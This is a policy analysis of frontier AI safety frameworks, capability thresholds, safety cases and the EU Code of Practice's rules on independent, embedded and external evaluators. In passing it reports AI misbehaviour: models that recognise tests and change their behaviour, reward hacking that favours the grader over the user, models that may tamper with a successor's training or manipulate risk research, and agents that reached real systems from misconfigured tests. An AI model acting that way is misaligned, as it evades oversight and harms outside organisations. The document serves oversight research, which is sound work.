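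In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

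The finding that Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 could mean that the model clearly falls short, or only that the evidence did not show that it reaches the threshold. Nobody can test CB-2 directly, because that would mean asking a team to develop a new weapon of mass death. Evaluators must instead rely on substitutes, such as harmless design tasks and expert opinion, which are likely to leave a wide range of results inconclusive. An authority could usefully ask Anthropic which result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

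A simple calculation shows how far apart the two meanings can be. Suppose experts initially give a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. They run a test that detects the ability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

The company can truthfully report that it found no evidence of the ability. But it has not ruled the ability out if its rule requires the chance to be below 5 per cent. A second clean test would reduce the chance to under 2 per cent, unless both tests miss the ability for the same reason, such as poor prompts, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

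A wrong answer about CB-2 would have had fairly modest effects under Anthropic's own plan. At CB-1 the company maintains ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on trusted users' access and security for the model's weights. At CB-2 it would extend protections at least that strong to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, with CB-2 safeguards that can withstand even well-resourced attackers. That would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding level on RAND's scale.

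In May 2026, four months before the Opus 5.5 finding, Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition to match the threat better. Nothing suggests that it did so to help a particular model. But findings under the old and new definitions are not directly comparable, so outsiders cannot easily tell from the findings alone whether Anthropic's models are getting closer to the threshold.

### When a company can no longer rule something out

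Anthropic had already encountered this problem with AI research in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research and development. It admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the most immediate risks from a model with harmful aims of its own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

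This is a sensible response to an inconclusive result. The company does much of what a positive finding would require while leaving the finding open. This is harder to sustain when the safeguards are expensive, because the company must pay to protect against an ability its model may not have.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses the threshold if AI progress reaches double its usual rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so a normal yearly gain of ninefold would become 81-fold.

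Benchmarks alone cannot show whether a model has met the acceleration criterion, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without the model's help and separate that help from the effects of extra staff and computing power. Two competent teams could reach very different estimates. Anthropic counts expected as well as observed progress, probably because requiring proof that the doubling had happened might trigger safeguards too late.

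### Safety cases

A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that an AI system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) distinguishes the main arguments that can support one. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A control argument is that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the ability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

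One model may need several of these arguments. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic can no longer make an inability argument about known weapons, so it has to show that its safeguards work. For new weapons, it can still argue that the model is not capable enough. If that argument were wrong, Anthropic would be relying on safeguards it designed mainly for a different threat.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that, according to Astra's system card, monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released Astra anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In safety-case terms, OpenAI replaced part of a control argument with an alignment argument. The alignment argument is weaker because the evidence for it is largely good behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

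A safety case that set out each premise would make such a change easy to see. It would also show how a conclusion can be less certain than any of the evidence for it. If a case depends on five independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 per cent. Readers can easily miss this in a report that lists five reassuring test results.

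OpenAI proposed its own structure for safety cases in September 2026. The developer would still write the case and decide how much risk is acceptable, so the structure does not guarantee a sound conclusion. But the AI Office could question one premise at a time, for example whether the safeguard tests covered attackers with several accounts.

Anthropic also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments of the most capable models, and that they could manipulate the results. Its policy therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and careful analysis of whether key evidence is suspect. For example, a developer could have people repeat a sample of the tests without AI help, although this would be slow.

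### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, current and former staff of the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check their judgements.

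Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Subject | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
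| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies can improve their governance considerably by copying one another, but combining their best existing practices would still leave them below 40 per cent on risk analysis, which covers the use of test evidence. This is the lowest combined score of any subject. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so test results cannot show whether a risk exceeds the company's limit.

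Independent checks were also rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero too, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

These figures measure the companies' written commitments rather than the safety of their models, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and scoring involved judgement. The criteria follow a scheme published earlier by Campos, one of the study's co-authors, and others. A specialist with a different view of risk management could have chosen different weights. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its score applies to the previous version.

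The low scores are still a good reason not to accept a framework as proof that a company manages risk well. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for improving companies' internal work than for holding them to account. An authority that wants to use the frameworks for accountability has to demand more precise commitments.

### When a voluntary framework becomes legally relevant

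Under Commitment 1 of the Code, signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe, at a high level, their processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. METR interprets this to include how the signatory will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, which cover risk assessment, safeguards and security. The signatory chooses both the risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier.

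AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a Model Report shows how a company applied its framework to a particular model. The AI Office can compare the two, so it can now check the company's conduct against a document the company once wrote voluntarily. If the company promised in its framework to add safeguards at 50 per cent on a cyber test, and the Model Report shows a score of 55 per cent but no extra safeguards, the company has to explain why.

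Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such a comparison helps officials find the relevant promises, but they still have to check whether the company keeps them.

California's SB 53, which applies from January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to use safeguards "as appropriate" is hard to break, so the law gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks.

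The Code works against this incentive, because a vague framework can itself fall short of Commitment 1. CSET considers the minimum standard in the Safety and Security chapter far beyond current industry practice, which is consistent with the low scores in the SaferAI study. The Code's effect will depend largely on whether the AI Office rejects frameworks that lack measurable thresholds.

A company's best-known framework may not be the one with legal force. Anthropic states that it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including those of SB 53. If Anthropic broke a commitment in the policy, it would therefore not automatically violate the framework that California enforces or the one that the AI Office receives. An authority should check that the commitments in the separate documents are not weaker than those in the policy.

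### When the company writes its own criteria

A developer that sets the threshold, designs the test and interprets the score can influence the result at every stage without falsifying anything. Martino Lena gives an example from Astra's system card. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, since it could only raise the measured danger. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same model.

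Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to require developers to explain what they chose at each, without prescribing the choices itself. This would make results from different companies easier to compare, and it would take far less work than agreeing on a single correct method. However, a company could still make a bad choice and meet the requirement by explaining it well.

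Still, there is a serious case for company discretion, because developers often know their own models best and the science is changing too quickly for anyone to specify tests years in advance. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's review of the first year of its policy shows both the benefit and the danger of letting a company judge its own compliance. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed some evaluations three days late, which had given its staff time to draw out the model's abilities better. The delay probably improved the evidence. Anthropic also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but concluded that the risk of having substantially underestimated the model was low. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to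 six. Nobody outside the company had to agree with its conclusions or approve the change.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, makes a more limited argument for flexibility in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are persuasive, and they support discretion over methods more than over the final verdict.

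Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, rather than companies, eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, the AI Office is the closest equivalent in the EU.

### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

Some frameworks let a company change its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model. The reasoning behind these marginal-risk clauses is that releasing a model adds little danger when attackers can already use an equally dangerous one.

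OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

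Whereas OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor is careless, Anthropic makes some of its stricter commitments conditional on being confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. If no developer moves first, however, Anthropic's additional commitments would never take effect.

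The Code uses similar reasoning in one place, where it exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The argument is less convincing for releases, because two dangerous models can have different strengths, and an attacker whom one model refuses can try the other.

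Comparisons with competitors can also let standards decline gradually. If each company may release a model 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, eight such releases would more than double the accepted risk. OpenAI's requirement that it remain more protective than its competitor would prevent this if OpenAI can measure the competitor's safeguards accurately.

At a meeting on 17 July 2026 with companies that have signed the Code, the AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office published its own report of the meeting on 3 August, according to the German trade publication Digital Magazin.

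Digital Magazin reports stricter conditions, under which a company must document which competing model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out, and the Office may reject this evidence. CADE's summary mentions neither requirement, so they may not be the Office's settled view. Digital Magazin also reports that the Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

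The Office's statement does not bind the courts, but signatories would find it difficult to ignore because the Office assesses their frameworks. Article 55 supports a strict reading because it contains no exception for risks that a competitor has already created. Evidence about a competitor's model can help estimate how much harm a release would add, but it cannot by itself show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

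## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator

Companies have an interest in how their own tests turn out. Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, the Code's signatories must therefore also have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk before release, unless one of two exceptions applies.

### When a developer can do without outsiders

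A developer needs no outside test for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore avoid outside testing by comparing its new model with an older one that no outsider tested.

A newer model can also serve as the reference once its developer has completed the full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. A series of small updates, each compared with the one before, might therefore produce a model very different from the last version that outsiders examined. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a comparison with that version.

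The other exception applies if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The search must start early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the developer finds nobody, it can release the model but must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since the tests usually need another 20 business days, a developer should start looking at least eight weeks before release. Contracts will add to that time, as will the background checks the Code requires for contractors who might get access to unreleased weights.

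The Code does not specify what terms the developer must offer in its search. A developer that offered low pay and banned publication might attract no qualified applicants and then claim the exception. It must justify the claim in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask to see the public call and the reasons candidates gave for declining.

### The three qualification criteria

An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. A virologist who has never tested a language model would not qualify alone, nor would a skilled red team that kept its findings on unprotected laptops.

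The developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report. It must also attach any available evaluator reports, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract might therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, even though the developer must disclose all relevant results. Officials who receive a developer's summary without the evaluator's report should ask about the contract's confidentiality terms.

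Evaluators have clearer rights after a model is released. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release, when a critical finding could still change the launch decision.

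### The dispute over compulsory external testing

During the drafting of the Code, interface, a Berlin think tank, argued that third-party assessment should be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It accepted that few organisations could do the work, but expected that a firm requirement would give new ones the confidence to enter the market. Without a requirement, evaluators have little reason to hire specialists such as virologists, because any developer can choose to do its own testing instead.

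The main legal argument against requiring outside evaluation is that a code explaining how to comply with the AI Act should not add a duty that Article 55 leaves out. There are also practical objections, since giving outsiders access to an unreleased model creates another way to steal it, and a shortage of evaluators could delay releases.

A rough calculation suggests the shortage is manageable. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. If ten providers each released four models a year, and each model needed a separate test for each of the four risks the Code specifies, evaluators would run 160 tests a year. At 20 business days each, that is 3,200 days of work, or about 15 teams working full time. The real need would be higher, because releases cluster and uplift studies take longer, but it would not require a large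 industry.

The final text is close to what interface wanted. It makes external evaluation the default and allows an exemption when a provider searches for a qualified independent evaluator and can't find one, though it gives 20 business days only as an example of how long the search might last. It also adds the exception for similarly safe models and leaves out interface's proposed accreditation scheme.

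The legal objection still matters for developers that have not signed the Code. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, traces the involvement of external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b). That provision requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outsiders, so this reading is open to challenge too.

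### What independence means

The chapter's glossary defines independence separately from the three qualification criteria. An "independent external" person or organisation does not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies to help ensure this.

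The glossary does not specify how much money creates financial dependence. Suppose a developer pays €1.2 million for an evaluation. For a small non-profit with an annual income of €4 million, that is 30 per cent, and losing the client could mean dismissing a third of its staff. For a consultancy with €400 million in revenue, it is 0.3 per cent, but the consultancy might earn much more by installing the developer's products for its own clients. An authority that counted only evaluation fees would favour large firms and overlook their biggest conflict of interest.

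Operational dependence is harder to define because Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to supply access, information and other resources, including computing power. Using the developer's computers for one test therefore cannot by itself disqualify an evaluator. A more workable criterion is whether the evaluator could continue its other work if the developer withdrew everything it provides.

Stock ownership can also compromise independence, because an evaluator's director who owns shares in the developer profits from a successful launch even if the evaluator does not otherwise depend on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is more explicit about this than the Code and states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator that tests a safeguard it helped design has a similar conflict of interest, because a bad result would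 reflect on its own work.

The glossary's definition also covers only the evaluator's ties to the signatory. Read literally, it would include an organisation that depended on a rival developer, although the rival might welcome a damaging report. The Act is stricter with notified bodies, which must also be independent of the provider's competitors. When the Commission appoints experts for its own evaluations, it must consider their ties to any AI company. The AI Office could apply the same approach to external evaluators by examining their conflict-of-interest policies, which the glossary already mentions.

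### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office has started developing a system to score external evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited people with experience of high-quality model evaluations or a strong record in AI governance to an online workshop. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

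The European Commission says evaluators should have expertise in the risk, be able to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants gave the proposal positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

Unsurprisingly, independence needed clarification. The Office selected people partly for their experience of running evaluations, so it probably consulted some of the organisations it would later score. These organisations know well how contracts with developers work, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet. The Office published the objections and its answers in its October report, which at least lets others judge whether the answers are convincing.

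If an authority scores evaluators on several criteria, a minimum score for each would fit the Code better than an average, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose the authority gave up to five points each for expertise, testing skill, security and independence, and accepted an average of 3.5. An evaluator with scores of 5, 5, 4 and 0 would pass even though the developer controlled it. That would contradict the Code, under which an organisation that depends on the signatory is not an independent evaluator, however skilled it is.

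The October report sets out the Office's current views, which are not binding and may change as the field develops. A developer may appoint an evaluator that would score badly, but it should expect the Office to question the choice. Under the June call, the workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations under Article 92, so a good score would not qualify an organisation for either role.

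The Office probably already knows a good deal about how developers choose evaluators. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the August questions about independent external evaluations were part of a separate set of requests on safety and security, whose recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

### How access limits what evaluators can find

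Even a highly qualified, fully independent evaluator can miss a danger if the developer restricts the evaluator's access. Access covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Evaluators often describe access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box.

| Access to the model | What evaluators can do | What they may still miss |
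|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would | Abilities that refusals hide, and the reasoning behind an answer |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, or use a version with fewer safeguards | Abilities that appear only after further training, and knowledge the model does not put into words |
| White-box | Also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it | Dangers in how the company uses and monitors the model |

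The boundaries between access levels vary, and some evaluators count access to a version of the model without safeguards as a separate kind. The Code requires only "adequate" access and does not set a level for each risk, so a developer can argue that black-box access is enough for a particular test.

Restricted access can produce a false negative, a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has. Suppose a developer will add safeguards against theft if its model can solve 30 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Without its existing safeguards, the model can solve 30 of 50 tasks, or 60 per cent. The outside evaluators get only the public version, which gives useless answers to 40 of the tasks because they look like attacks. It tries properly on the other ten and solves six, so it scores 12 per cent on the full set, below the developer's threshold.

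The evaluators record 6 successes in 50 tasks, or 12 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 6 to 24 per cent, so they conclude with apparent confidence that the model is below the threshold. More tasks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Anyone who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and it would then succeed five times as often as the evaluators reported.

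If the public version openly refused the 40 tasks, careful evaluators would notice and report that they had measured only ten. The false negative is much more likely if the model gives vague or slightly wrong answers, because it then appears unable to do the tasks. Evaluators with access to the unrestricted version would find the true figure. The model's written reasoning might also show that it was withholding better answers.

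The 12 per cent figure would instead be good evidence that ordinary customers cannot get much help with hacking from the public version. An evaluator's report should therefore state which version the team tested, which requests for access the developer refused, and which conclusions it cannot draw because of those refusals. The Code lets a developer have the evaluators report their access directly to the AI Office instead of describing it in its own Model Report. The Office should prefer direct reports, since evaluators have less reason than the developer to call their access adequate.

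Evaluators also need access that protects their tests from the developer. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories may not undermine the integrity of external tests by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. For its own evaluations, the Commission can order a provider to switch off logging. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on the draft of that rule and argued that the forms of access it covers directly support the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks.

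### The case for embedded evaluation

The main reason to embed evaluators in an AI company is that even white-box access to a finished model does not show them everything the company does with it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to argue for embedded evaluators. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, external evaluators often received a model only shortly before its public release.

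Apollo gives several reasons why such late tests are insufficient. A model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing the model would not reveal a gap in that monitoring. Finally, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

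Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI supports the argument. It found that during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. An evaluator can see this trend by comparing versions from different stages of training. Testing only the final version would reveal the result, but not when the trend began or which training method might have caused it.

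Apollo provides evaluation services, so it would gain from a rule requiring embedded evaluators. Its argument about timing is still strong because it does not depend on trusting Apollo. An evaluator who arrives in the last weeks of development cannot prevent an incident that happened months earlier.

Other proposals include a white paper from GovAI and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 cites both as examples of the approach. It also cites the Forum's conditions and Apollo's principles as examples of what a useful proposal could cover.

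### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can examine such information and publish their evidence and conclusions. METR had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year.

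UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report on the arrangement. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly say what kind of information it removed and whether it considers the removal justified.

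Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level. "Independent evaluation" can therefore mean very different arrangements even within one company, so an authority has to check the terms of each one.

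OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of these projects, in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors.

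| Evaluator and host | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic cannot block publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access limited to the project; Apollo can publicly explain its conditions and limits |
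| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Review of existing evaluations |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, for debugging and alignment | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish what it discovers |

Four months is about four times the 20 business days considered appropriate for most tests under the Code. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. That may well be correct, since the Accord is less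 demanding than Altman's pledge.

The difference matters to anyone using the results as evidence. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion, the finding covers only the models and records that OpenAI let it examine. A team with employee-like access could investigate a suspicion in other departments. Goodfire's project is useful research, but an assessment meant mainly for the developer's own staff is closer to consultancy than to an independent check.

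### Deeper access and dependence on the host

Embedded evaluators learn more, but they also have more reason to avoid offending the company. They share an office with the people whose work they judge, and they may hope for jobs there. The company can also end the arrangement, so an evaluator may fear that it won't be invited back if it publishes a harsh report.

Suppose evaluators with limited access find 60 per cent of serious flaws and report all of them, while an embedded team finds 90 per cent but leaves out one in five to stay on good terms with its host. The embedded team still reports 72 per cent of all serious flaws, and it would report fewer than the other evaluators only if it left out more than a third of what it found. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they suggest that moderate bias does not cancel out a large gain in access.

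Still, readers can allow for an evaluator's limited access more easily than for an embedded team's omissions. Evaluators can state that they had only the public version of a model, but readers won't know about a finding that an embedded team decided not to mention. An authority should therefore give more weight to an embedded team's criticism than to its reassurance, since pressure from the host would normally make a report milder.

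Publication rights, such as Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work and METR's right to comment on removed passages, make it harder for a company to shape a report unnoticed. They work less well against self-censorship, because an evaluator that wants another contract may choose not to use them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about the depth of access but misleading about power. Regulators employ and assign bank inspectors, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

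Funding can also affect an evaluator's independence. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay evaluators and calls for a viable business model. Most of the evaluators are small non-profits. Working for several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on each of them, and METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But if the same few organisations assess every leading company, a blind spot in one evaluator's methods will affect the evidence on several models.

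Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to embedding external assessors.

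Outsiders cannot tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed the three, but the dispute shows that a right of access to staff is of little use if staff do not know what they may say. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A written rule protecting these conversations would be stronger, because an employee could rely on it in a dispute.

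### Questions for the January 2027 workshop

The AI Office will discuss embedded evaluation at an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission has invited proposals and will use them to select participants. It particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations or will do so soon. The Office will combine the proposals in one document, and participants can comment on it before the workshop.

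The Office asks what qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline it discussed in July, and how to credit work they did under confidentiality agreements, which may include their best work. A developer could confirm that the work took place, but a reference from a former client is poor evidence of independence. The Office also asks whether there should be public tiers of embedded evaluators and who could grade them.

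The Office asks whether evaluators might need access to training data, monitoring systems, incident records or models that only the company's staff use, or advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how evaluators could widen the scope of their work midway and how to resolve disputes about this. Often only the company will know what lies outside the agreed scope, so a rule that lets evaluators ask for more access and publish any refusal would probably be more useful than a long fixed list of what they can access.

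The questions on publication cover what evaluators may disclose, on what grounds a company may remove or delay material, and how a report should deal with the gaps. One suggestion is for the report to state what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. This would help the AI Office a great deal, because leaving out customer names removes almost nothing of value, but leaving out the number of failed monitoring alerts may remove the report's main finding.

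The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Rotation limits friendships with the host company's staff but wastes knowledge. If a new evaluator needs a month to learn the company's systems, evaluators who are replaced every four months spend a quarter of their time learning, compared with a twelfth if they are replaced once a year. Cooling-off periods avoid this problem because they restrict only where evaluators can work afterwards, but they may make recruitment harder in a field where developers are the main employers.

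### Containing the model during a test

None of the workshop's illustrative questions covers whether evaluators can keep a model contained, although the incidents of 2026 suggest that they should have to prove that they can. Misconfigured evaluations let AI agents reach real systems at organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

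The Code's security criterion covers only part of this problem. "Information security protocols" mainly protect secrets from leaks or theft, and an evaluator could encrypt every file but still give a hacking agent an open internet connection. Another part of the Code requires signatories to isolate models with sandboxes, but Appendix 3.5 does not expressly list containment among the qualifications for outside evaluators.

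The AI Office could include it in the scoring. For tests of hacking ability, an evaluator might have to show that its test network has no route to the internet, that someone watches the agent while it runs, and that staff can stop it at once. Running a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address would be an easy way to check the network's isolation. The evaluator should repeat this check whenever it changes the set-up, since the change may have opened a connection.

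Contracts should also settle who reports an escape. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, but it places no such duty on outside evaluators. If an evaluator waited three weeks to tell the developer, the five days would start only then, unless the developer had already found out. A clause requiring the evaluator to notify the developer within 24 hours would remove most of that delay.

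## Ways to tie the strength of evidence to regulatory treatment

Several of the Code's rules already make a developer's duties depend on how good its evidence is, although the Code has no scale for grading evaluations. These rules are scattered through the text and mostly lack numbers.

### Links already in the Code

Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers the clearest reward for strong evidence. A developer that shows its model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model does not have to hire outside testers before release, give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the developer shows this for every systemic risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update of the report. In both cases, the developer must still run its own evaluations of the model.

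The model's benchmark scores must not be meaningfully higher than the reference model's, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm or know of anything else that would materially raise the risk. The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models, so the reference will usually be the developer's previous model. Because the benchmarks can be "light-weight", a developer can use evidence that is easy to produce to avoid producing evidence that takes much more work.

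The comparison applies to one risk at a time. If a new model is no better at biology than its predecessor but much better at hacking, the developer still needs outside testers for hacking. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do everything the exemption let it skip. A problem discovered in an old model could therefore affect every later model that relies on it.

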